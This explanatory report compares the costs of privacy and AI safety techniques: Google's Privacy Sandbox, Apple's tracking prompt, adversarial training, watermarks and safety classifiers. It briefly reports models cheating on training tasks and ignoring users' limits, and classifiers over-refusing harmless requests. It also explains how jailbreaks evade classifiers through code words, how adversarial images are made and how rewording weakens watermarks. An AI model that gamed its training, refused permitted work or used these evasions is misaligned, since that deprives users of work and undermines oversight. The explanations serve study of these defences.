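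Google's figure for Ad Manager is the outlier. Google's headline results excluded traffic that the Sandbox couldn't yet handle but that Google planned to support later. The CMA found that some results were worse when this traffic was included. Google also ran its test before most other companies had started using the tools, so its own ad businesses may have faced less competition in the Sandbox group.

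The Sandbox might have performed better if Google had gone ahead with removing cookies for all Chrome users. The CMA notes that only some of the industry took part in the tests, and that Google improved the tools afterwards. Advertisers in the experiment could also move their money to the many Chrome users who still had cookies. If everybody had lost cookies at once, some of that money might have come back to publishers, though some might have gone to search engines or social networks.

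The Sandbox preserved retargeting much better than publisher revenue. In a separate study of more than 2,000 advertisers by the same three researchers, clicks on retargeted ads fell by 88% without cookies but only 47% with the Sandbox. The ads performed almost as well per dollar as before, but too few publishers and ad marketplaces offered space through the Sandbox.

The other two tools, Topics and Attribution Reporting, did worse. Three companies tested whether Topics improved on other methods of choosing ads, and all found that it hardly helped. In Google's own test of Attribution Reporting, more than two-thirds of campaigns on two of its three ad products had errors above 20% when measuring purchases that followed a click. Testers generally told the CMA that they would need the weakest privacy setting available to get acceptable results. If Google had agreed to that, Attribution Reporting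 might have survived, but only with weaker privacy protection.

### Who used the tools

Companies started adopting the Sandbox when they thought they were about to lose cookies. Beugin and colleagues tracked its use with Google's statistics on page loads and monthly crawls of the 100,000 most popular sites. Use rose from mid-2023, when Google made the tools widely available and set a date for its first restrictions on cookies. It levelled off by the third quarter of 2024, when Google abandoned its plan to remove cookies. Use never exceeded 23.1% of page loads for Attribution Reporting, 14% for Topics and 5.7% for Protected Audience.

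In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline by crawling the 10,000 most popular sites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Their main results cover the 3,200 to 3,800 sites each week where their software found a consent button and accepted tracking.

Protected Audience fell from about 8% of these sites in June to almost none by early August, more than two months before Google announced the tool's retirement on October 17. Topics stayed on about the same number of sites until the announcement, but fewer companies were using it. Shared Storage, a tool for keeping limited data across sites, dropped from 20 companies to 3 in July. It remained on about a fifth of sites until late November only because Google's own ad business kept using it.

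Grib and colleagues conclude that the market abandoned the Sandbox before Google did. The market did abandon it before Google announced its retirement, but Google had dropped its plan to remove cookies 11 months before their first crawl. Companies had little reason to maintain the tools by then, so we can't tell from the crawl whether they would have used them in a Chrome without cookies.

Of the ten tools in the crawl, only partitioned cookies became common. The browser keeps a separate set of these cookies for each site. The ad company in the earlier example would have one ID for a person at the shoe shop and an unrelated one at the newspaper, so it couldn't connect the two visits. Partitioned cookies can still store a shopping cart or the settings of an embedded video player.

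About half of the sites used partitioned cookies, but 75% still used ordinary third-party ones. Google's ad business set partitioned cookies on about 12% of sites and ordinary ones on about 55%. Beugin and colleagues found that, on average, only 6.7% of third-party cookies were partitioned. Partitioned cookies have survived, but mostly alongside the cookies they were meant to replace. One company's partitioned cookie gives a person little protection if another company on the same page sets an ordinary one.

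Beugin and colleagues also counted UA Client Hints, which the crawl left out. It was the most widely used Sandbox tool, appearing on 62% of page loads. Chrome had begun to hide some details about a visitor's device and browser, and UA Client Hints let websites request them. This could make tracking easier, because trackers can combine such details to recognise a browser without cookies, a method known as fingerprinting.

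*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cited low adoption and companies' feedback on the tools' value when Google retired most of them. Google kept partitioned cookies and a few tools for tasks such as logging in and preventing fraud.

### Apple's prompt

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier that works much like a third-party cookie. If a shopping app and a game both send it to the same ad company, the company can tell both apps are on the same phone. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required apps to ask permission before reading the identifier or otherwise combining a user's data with other companies' data for advertising. If the user refuses, the app receives a string of zeros instead of the identifier.

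The share of people who agree to tracking varies by app and country. Industry estimates have ranged from less than a quarter to about half, partly because some firms count only people who saw a prompt, while others include those who blocked all such requests in their settings.

An app loses less revenue when more users agree to tracking. Suppose an app shows one ad to each of 100 users and earns $2 from each user it can identify and $1 from each of the others. It earns $200 if it can identify everyone, $150 if 50 users agree to tracking (a 25% loss), and $125 if only 25 agree (a 37.5% loss).

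There is no equally good measurement of what real app makers lost, because Apple introduced the prompt for everybody instead of testing it on a random group. The best-known figure comes from Meta, which told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta's estimate had no control group, and the company had an interest in blaming Apple for slower growth. Still, the loss was large enough for a powerful company to complain about, and Apple kept the prompt despite the complaint.

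### What European regulators changed

European competition authorities have objected to how Apple applies the prompt but haven't made Apple remove it. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it about €98 million that December. Both authorities complained that app makers had to ask for consent twice, because Apple's prompt doesn't satisfy European privacy law by itself.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that Apple's own apps used more favourable consent prompts than other companies' apps, according to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). In August 2026, the office closed a four-year investigation by making promises from Apple legally binding. Apple will revise the prompt in Germany and other European countries and remove the word "tracking". Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des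 deutschen Bundeskartellamts* that Apple still maintains its rules were lawful.

The German terms last seven years. *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they let apps ask again after a user refuses and stop Apple from charging for the identifier. Advertising companies and newspaper publishers had long opposed Apple's system. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expects users to face longer and more complicated requests. Reuter's commentary, *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (2026), argues that the decision weakens the protection at users' expense.

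In the example above, raising the share of people who agree to tracking from 25% to 35% would increase the app's revenue from $125 to $135. If people agree because the new wording is clearer or fairer, the protection still works as intended. If they agree because they are confused or tired of being asked, the prompt survives in diluted form, protecting fewer of the people who don't want tracking. The opt-in rate alone can't show why people agreed. A test could do so by showing similar users the old and new wording, then asking what they thought they had agreed to.

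### Why Apple succeeded where Google didn't

One explanation is that a costly technique lasts when the company imposing it doesn't bear the cost and those affected have no easier substitute. Apple fits both conditions well. It earns most of its money from selling devices, so the loss of advertising revenue falls mainly on app makers and ad companies. Apps that want iPhone users have to accept Apple's rules. They can still try to fingerprint phones, but Apple forbids this without permission, and fingerprinting is less reliable than using an identifier.

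The evidence that substitutes mattered is particularly strong. Adoption of the Sandbox rose while companies expected to lose cookies and stopped rising when Google decided to keep them. Grib and colleagues also repeated their crawl with Firefox, which partitions third-party cookies automatically. Third parties set ordinary cookies on about 70% of sites in Chrome, and partitioned ones on about the same share in Firefox. Many of the same companies evidently kept operating under the stricter rule when they had no choice. This doesn't show that they earned as much, but the rule could last without their support.

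The evidence that the outcome depended on who bore the cost is mixed. Google did have money at stake. In its tests, advertisers spent 11 to 14% less through its two main tools for buying ads on other companies' sites, even with the Sandbox. Less accurate measurement alone reduced revenue by up to 10% on Google Search and by 10 to 20% on YouTube. The three browsers that restrict cookies by default belong to organisations that don't run advertising businesses like Google's. But those three and Chrome are a very small sample, and Google knew from the start that cookies were valuable. Its own 2019 study had found that publishers lost an average of 52% of their revenue without cookies, yet the company still spent more than four years planning to remove them.

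Google might have gained from the change if its rivals had lost more. Two ad companies told the CMA that Google's share of their spending on ad space roughly tripled in the Sandbox group. The CMA thought such large gains were unlikely to last, because few of Google's competitors had been ready for the test. But the possibility that Google would gain on its rivals helps explain why regulators were suspicious of a privacy measure that reduced Google's revenue.

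Antitrust pressure is therefore a serious alternative explanation. The CMA began investigating in early 2021 over concerns that removing cookies would favour Google's ad products, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*. In 2022, Google made legally binding promises about how it would develop and test the replacements, and agreed not to remove cookies until the CMA had considered its remaining concerns. Delay hurt Google, which had to deal with the regulator before it could impose its limits, but helped Apple, which introduced its prompt first and kept it in place while regulators investigated.

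This pressure can't be separated from the test results. In July 2024, shortly after the tests ended, Google abandoned its plan to remove cookies. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi say that their findings and those of other studies informed the decision, and the CMA had planned to use the same tests to judge the effect on competition. A 30% loss for publishers was both a commercial problem for Google and a reason for the regulator to object. Once Google had decided to keep cookies, the CMA released the company from its promises, although all 15 responses to the CMA's consultation opposed this.

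Poor design made both problems worse. Slow auctions prevented some ads from loading, and noisy reports made it harder for advertisers to see what worked. Google would probably have met much less resistance to removing cookies if the Sandbox had recovered nearly all of the lost revenue. But design alone doesn't explain why Apple's limits lasted, because they also left advertisers with much less information. Apple's system didn't have to be as good as the old one because app makers couldn't choose between them.

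User demand explains less of the difference. Many iPhone users refuse tracking when a prompt asks them directly, so they do seem to want privacy, at least when they give up nothing for it, and Apple can use that preference to sell phones. But Chrome users could already block third-party cookies in their settings or install another browser for free, and too few did to make Google follow its competitors. In April 2025, Google dropped its plan to ask Chrome users about cookies in a separate prompt. If it had asked, many might have refused, as iPhone users did, and advertisers would have had a reason to keep using the Sandbox.

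## Which costly techniques did companies decline to adopt?

Advertisers tried Google's Privacy Sandbox before abandoning it, but some other techniques have been researched for years and have hardly any commercial users. Adversarial training, which makes a model resist deliberately altered inputs, greatly reduces accuracy and protects against attacks that few companies have seen. Certified robustness and encrypted inference have few users mainly because they are too slow. Text watermarks have almost no effect on quality, yet OpenAI held one back for years, partly because it feared losing users. It announced one for ChatGPT in October 2026, when European law required it.

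### Training a model against attacks

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a truck. An attacker with a copy of the model calculates how a slight shift in each pixel would affect the model's error, shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats until the answer changes.

In adversarial training, a model learns from examples altered to fool it. Given a photo of a cat, the software alters the photo, within a fixed limit, to make the model as likely as possible to misclassify it, then trains the model to answer "cat" anyway. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that the model may learn to resist only the kind of attack it trained on. Researchers therefore usually test it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

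A common benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. ImageNet is harder, with larger photos in 1,000 categories, and the usual limit there is 4.

Most papers on adversarial training don't say how accurate the model would have been without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 published models. The CIFAR-10 models from 2018 averaged 87.1% accuracy on unaltered photos, although an ordinary design from 2016 could already reach 96%. The table gives the figures for later years.

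| Year | CIFAR-10: average with adversarial training | CIFAR-10: best ordinary model | ImageNet: average with adversarial training | ImageNet: best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87.0% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 72.6% | 91.0% |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 99.5% | 77.4% | 91.0% |

The gap has narrowed, but in 2024 it was still 8 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered photos and 75.3% of photos altered by AutoAttack. On unaltered photos, it makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model.

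Part of this gap exists because robustness researchers often use older designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average accuracy loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These losses are still far larger than those caused by monotonicity constraints on large consumer loan datasets.

Training also takes much more computing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that creating a single altered image for a test takes dozens of passes through the model, and it used only a quarter of the test photos to save computing. Training typically uses fewer passes per image. If the software makes ten passes to alter each photo and one more to learn from it, a training run that would have cost $10,000 costs about $110,000. The extra cost is limited to training, because the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary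 one.

### Why few companies wanted it

Whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose a company can choose between the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which we assume gets every attacked photo wrong, and the most robust one. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than 7% of the photos are attacked. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one photo in 1,300. Attacks might be that frequent and harmful for a system that screens for banned images, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photos.

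Surveys suggest that companies reason roughly like this, when they think about the problem at all. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) drew on interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues summarise it in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), reporting that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. They also cite a study of 72 practitioners that found little awareness of such threats, because getting the product to work came first.

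Kakkad and colleagues' own survey had only 12 participants. Of the eight with experience of neural networks, seven had used the type most common in image recognition, but only four thought it might have security problems.

These studies are better evidence about awareness than about adversarial training itself, so the claim that it is rare in commercial products rests partly on the lack of companies that advertise it. Companies do retrain spam filters and chatbots on tricks that people have already used against them, which is a looser form of the same idea and isn't meant to resist every possible small change.

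Nearly all the pressures that kept other techniques in use were missing here. A customer can see that a classifier makes more mistakes, but can't see its resistance to an attack that hasn't happened. Someone harmed by an altered image might never learn why the system failed, so a lawsuit is unlikely. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause errors. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, and a company could try to meet this requirement by filtering suspicious inputs instead.

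### Guarantees and encryption

Certified robustness guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, whereas adversarial training can't prove that a new attack will fail. In one method, randomized smoothing, the software makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the photo can't change it, except with a very small probability that the user sets in advance.

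In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet photos, but only against small changes by an attacker. The largest permitted change, spread evenly over a typical photo, would move each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 0 to 255. The method also classified 100,000 noisy copies of each photo, which would take 100 seconds at a millisecond per copy.

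In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the 49% to 71% by having a second model remove the noise before classification. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, but the software still had to run the model many times for each photo. That is too slow for most products, and customers seem unlikely to pay for a guarantee against changes this small.

Encrypted inference protects the user's data instead of the model. With homomorphic encryption, a phone encrypts a photo, a server runs calculations on the encrypted version, and only the phone can decrypt the answer. In *CryptoNets* (2016), Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues recognised handwritten digits this way with 99% accuracy. Each run took 250 seconds but could process 4,096 images at once. The method therefore suits a hospital that analyses its records overnight much better than a person waiting for a reply.

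Methods and hardware have become much faster since then, and the technique has found a small commercial niche. Apple uses it to match landmarks in people's photos against a database without seeing the photos. The phone does most of the processing and the server only compares short lists of numbers, whereas a large language model needs vastly more calculation for every word.

For tasks that need more computation, companies can use secure server hardware instead of encryption, as Google now does for Gboard. The hardware is cheaper and adds little delay, but it requires more trust. Customers who care about privacy may not see enough difference between the two to wait for encryption, which protects them more strongly.

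### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". A watermark makes that random choice depend on a secret key and the last few words, so somebody with the key can later recognise the pattern.

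SynthID-Text, the method Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each word through a small tournament. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. The software draws two candidates using those probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding words to compute a value between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and chooses the one with the higher value.

Both candidates will be "grey" 36% of the time and "overcast" 16% of the time. The other 48% of the time there is one of each, and either is equally likely to have the higher value. "Grey" therefore wins 36% plus 24%, or 60% of the time, the same as without the watermark. The key biases the choice in any one sentence, but the biases cancel out over many different sentences. The full method, described in *MirrorMark* (2026), adds more rounds with new values in each, so three rounds would start with eight candidates.

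To check a text, the detector recalculates the values of its words. Ordinary text should average about 0.5. In watermarked text, when two different words compete, the winner's value averages 0.67 because it is the higher of two random numbers. If the candidates differ half of the time, the overall average after one round is about 0.58.

Short texts are hard to identify because chance typically moves the average by 0.06 over 25 words, so a result of 0.58 is weak evidence of a watermark. Over 400 words, chance typically moves the average by only 0.014, which makes 0.58 strong evidence. Factual passages and code are also hard to identify, because often only one word is right and both candidates are the same.

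### Google launched a watermark while OpenAI waited

*Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses. Google gave some users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for those answers and for ordinary ones. In a separate controlled study, raters who saw both kinds of answer side by side also found no difference in quality.

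Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, and an average could hide a small loss in one kind of task. But we would expect this result from a method that leaves the average probabilities unchanged. A study for the European Commission (2026) also found that watermarking methods don't significantly reduce text quality and take little computation compared with generating the text.

Google then used the watermark in the Gemini app and website, which *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes as the first real-world deployment for a language model. The paper found no sign of the watermark in Gemini's API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, and this matched what Google had said. The deployment was voluntary, although the EU had already adopted its AI Act, and it left out the business customers who might have minded the watermark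 most.

OpenAI also had a watermark, which it had been discussing for about two years and could have released a year earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024. The watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text, according to internal documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*.

A survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a tool to detect AI text by four to one, according to a Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024). But in another survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said such a tool would put them off (The Decoder, 2024). According to the Journal, these users would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. If 30% of users cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%.

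The two surveys probably differ because most of the people who benefit from a watermark don't pay for the product. A teacher wants to know whether ChatGPT wrote an essay, but the student who used it would often prefer that the teacher not find out. Watermarking can therefore drive away customers, an effect that tests of text quality don't measure. The size of this effect depends on who can use the detector. If nobody can, few customers will leave, but the watermark won't help the teacher.

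OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said people could easily remove the watermark by translating the text or having another AI reword it. It also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language and could lead to false accusations. Even a low error rate produces many errors if enough people use the detector.

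### What the law changed in 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

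California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer detection tools, but it doesn't cover text. The US has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, according to CEPA, a think tank. So if companies were responding to the law, they should have changed how they treat text in Europe first.

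On October 5, OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks, along with text from its coding agent, Codex. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company decided against a global default. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

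OpenAI had been less reluctant to watermark other media. It began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May and to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and anyone can check for them. People may mind less if others know that their picture came from AI than if others know that their essay did. Image watermarks also survive ordinary editing better than text watermarks.

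Anthropic went further than the law required. It uses a version of SynthID-Text and cites the AI Act as its reason, but it applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for both old and new models, including for text that customers get through the API or cloud companies. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. Anthropic is still considering other approaches to regions, so it may later remove the watermark outside Europe.

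On July 24, Google, which already marked Gemini's text, signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. It also warned that further rules could harm Europe's competitiveness, Search Engine Journal reports.

OpenAI's regional approach is some of the clearest evidence so far that a rule, rather than a smaller loss of quality, led a company to adopt a technique. OpenAI had a working watermark by 2023, and Google's test had shown by 2024 that a watermark needn't reduce quality, but OpenAI turned its watermark on by default only where the law required it. The law also removed much of the competitive risk identified in the 2023 survey, because every rival serving Europe has to mark its text too.

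Outside Europe, Anthropic is now in the position that worried OpenAI, because Claude watermarks its text and ChatGPT does not by default. TechRadar's headline, *I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers*, quoted a prediction that this would drive customers away. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected to letting a watermark influence word choice at all. Experts rejected the claim that the watermark makes the writing worse, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Waters (2026), in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, reports that other users worried a watermark could make their own writing look AI-generated after Claude had edited or translated it. People often threaten to leave a product and then stay, so figures on how many customers Anthropic loses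 outside Europe would be better evidence than the survey.

### Did the rejected techniques work well enough?

Companies may have rejected some of these techniques for offering too little protection rather than for reducing accuracy too much. This seems largely true of adversarial training. AutoAttack still defeats the most robust CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of photos. If an attacker can choose among ten photos, and each has a separate one-in-four chance of working, at least one will work about 94% of the time. The attacker could also try something the training didn't cover, such as rotating the photo or putting a sticker on the object. A rule that required adversarial training would have made companies accept many more mistakes on ordinary inputs for a defence that a persistent attacker could still beat.

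Lack of demand doesn't explain this weakness very well, because adversarial training has improved slowly on ordinary accuracy despite a decade of intense academic research and a public leaderboard. Still, Google kept improving differential privacy partly because Gboard used it, and a technique without customers may never get that kind of attention.

The argument is weaker for text watermarks, although they do have limits. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of watermarked psychology passages that are 200 tokens long and 95% of 400-token ones. It does much worse on mathematics, and the detection rate falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

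Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 2,000. At a detection rate of 95%, the detector correctly flags 1,900 essays and wrongly flags 80 of the other 8,000, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. If the students who used ChatGPT all change enough words to cut the detection rate to 17%, the detector correctly flags only 340 essays and still wrongly flags 80, so about 19% of its flags are wrong. The university could choose a stricter threshold to reduce wrong flags, but the detector would then catch even fewer of the edited essays.

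These are good reasons not to punish anyone based on a watermark alone, and they support OpenAI's decision to restrict the detector. They don't explain why OpenAI waited until 2026. OpenAI has adopted the new watermark where it had to, even though the watermark still fades when people reword or translate the text, which was the company's main public objection to the old one in 2024.

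## What do safety methods cost AI developers today, and who makes them pay?

OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only where the law requires it. No law requires most of the other safety methods in leading AI products, yet developers use several that make their products noticeably worse. Some methods make a model both safer and more useful, but the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 lowered its score on one coding test by about 8%. Developers have mostly accepted such losses voluntarily, and customers have pressed them to make the losses smaller. New laws mainly require disclosure. The US government did force a developer to withdraw its best models once, in June 2026, and they returned with a stricter safeguard.

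### Three kinds of alignment tax

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with the best system built without that effort. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its performance. The EA Forum's entry on the term credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses: getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it.

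*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts. The performance tax is the model's loss of ability, the development tax is the money and effort spent on staff, computing and human feedback, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay in releasing the model.

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing would make up for the loss. If a safer model has to answer every question twice and submit the better answer to match the original, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of its tasks, the three extra attempts on each make the tax 30%. (Leike gets 40% by counting the first attempt too.) This method converts lost test points into money, but it works only when more computing can recover the lost performance, and a model that refuses a question because of a safeguard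 will usually refuse it on later attempts too.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because businesses that use a model through an API can easily switch to another. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which more people went on to use. Leike admits that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

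The other two taxes can fall with practice. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. OpenAI took about nine months to train GPT-3 to follow instructions this way, but later needed only about three because it could reuse much of the data and code.

### Safety training that customers prefer

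InstructGPT is also the best example of a negative tax. The original GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than to help the person who wrote it. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers significantly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion, even when the larger model's prompt included worked examples.

The training made the model worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Most customers chose the models trained this way, so OpenAI kept using the method without a law requiring it.

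Some newer safety work probably benefits customers in the same way. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its latest model at the time cheated less often on training tasks than the previous one and was less likely to ignore a user's explicit limits. Customers who ask an AI agent to fix a program don't want it to disable a test instead. Businesses also want agents that resist prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. We can't calculate a tax from the report's comparison because the two models differ in many other ways.

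Safety training also doesn't have to make a model refuse many more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's report on Fable 5, the model itself very rarely refused them. Most of the mistaken refusals that customers complained about came from separate systems that screen conversations.

### Cheaper screening

Anthropic calls these systems classifiers. They are smaller AI models that look for dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and block them. They mainly defend against jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a model's safety training.

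Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defense against jailbreaks whose early prototype refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. An improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published about a year later, explains how the company lowered both costs. The old classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could use "food flavourings" as code for dangerous chemicals. A classifier that read the request and answer together cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computation.

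Anthropic therefore added a check that runs before the classifier and needs much less computing. As the main model writes an answer, it produces long lists of numbers that it would normally discard. A simple calculation on those numbers, called a probe, can flag suspicious-looking conversations, and the classifier runs only on those. Suppose the classifier needs half as much computing as the answer itself. Running it on every conversation would add 50% to the computing needed, but if the probe flags only 2% of conversations, the classifier adds 1%.

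The finished system added about 1% to computing. During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 per million instead of 3,800. Anthropic's testers also found it harder to beat than the old system; they found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The method's drawbacks shrank without weakening its protection, much as happened with Google's private training for Gboard.

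### What Fable 5's safeguards cost

Anthropic soon screened more topics, which increased the burden on users again. It had judged Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new and more capable class, too good at hacking for general release. On June 9, 2026, it launched a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered the flagged requests, and users got a notice when this happened. Anthropic said at launch that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

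That average is of little use to a biologist, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch most questions about biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected measurements from independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

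Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with the weaker model's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. A chemist might therefore see little reason to pay for the model, although an accountant might never notice the safeguards.

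Anthropic accepted this performance tax to avoid a longer delay. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have held back the release by weeks or months. Anthropic also incurred a development tax when it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

By August 7, Anthropic had retrained the biology classifier and reduced its interventions by about 85% in tests. Most of the reduction was in everyday questions about health and schoolwork, and Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology and drug design. In September, Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic loosening its rules to let the public model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

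Fable 5.1 also allows an unusually clean measurement of how much safeguards lower a model's score, because Anthropic sells the same model with fewer restrictions to approved organisations as Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by 5.1 points, or 8.4%, even though a weaker Claude model completed the cybersecurity tasks that they blocked.

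A loss of this size can change a model's rank. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% on the same test, which would put Astra behind Mythos 5.1 but ahead of Fable 5.1. The two companies may have run the test differently, so this comparison is rough. Even with the safeguards, though, Fable 5.1 led every rival in Anthropic's own comparison at its release. A company with a lead can accept a loss that would push another company into second place.

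### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot could not rely on classifiers for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anybody with the weights can run the model without a classifier. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. It aimed to preserve the model's general programming skills.

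Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The drop from 90.5% to 81% mostly measures the intended protection. The filtering may also have weakened the model on legitimate work, such as ordinary programming or testing a company's own defences, but we would need the unfiltered version's scores on that work to measure the loss. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so the filtering can't have badly damaged its coding.

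The protection seems modest. The released model solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor, and an attacker who wants a stronger open model can download DeepSeek's. But Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights more capable of cyberattacks than the best existing open model. On these figures, filtering achieved that, because the unfiltered version would have surpassed that model.

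Moonshot had several possible reasons to filter its training data. NIST, the US standards institute, had published tests by American and British government researchers in which Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology. Neither the tests nor the proposal required the filtering, and it doesn't appear to have hurt the model's standing. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 3 the model led the open models in an independent ranking.

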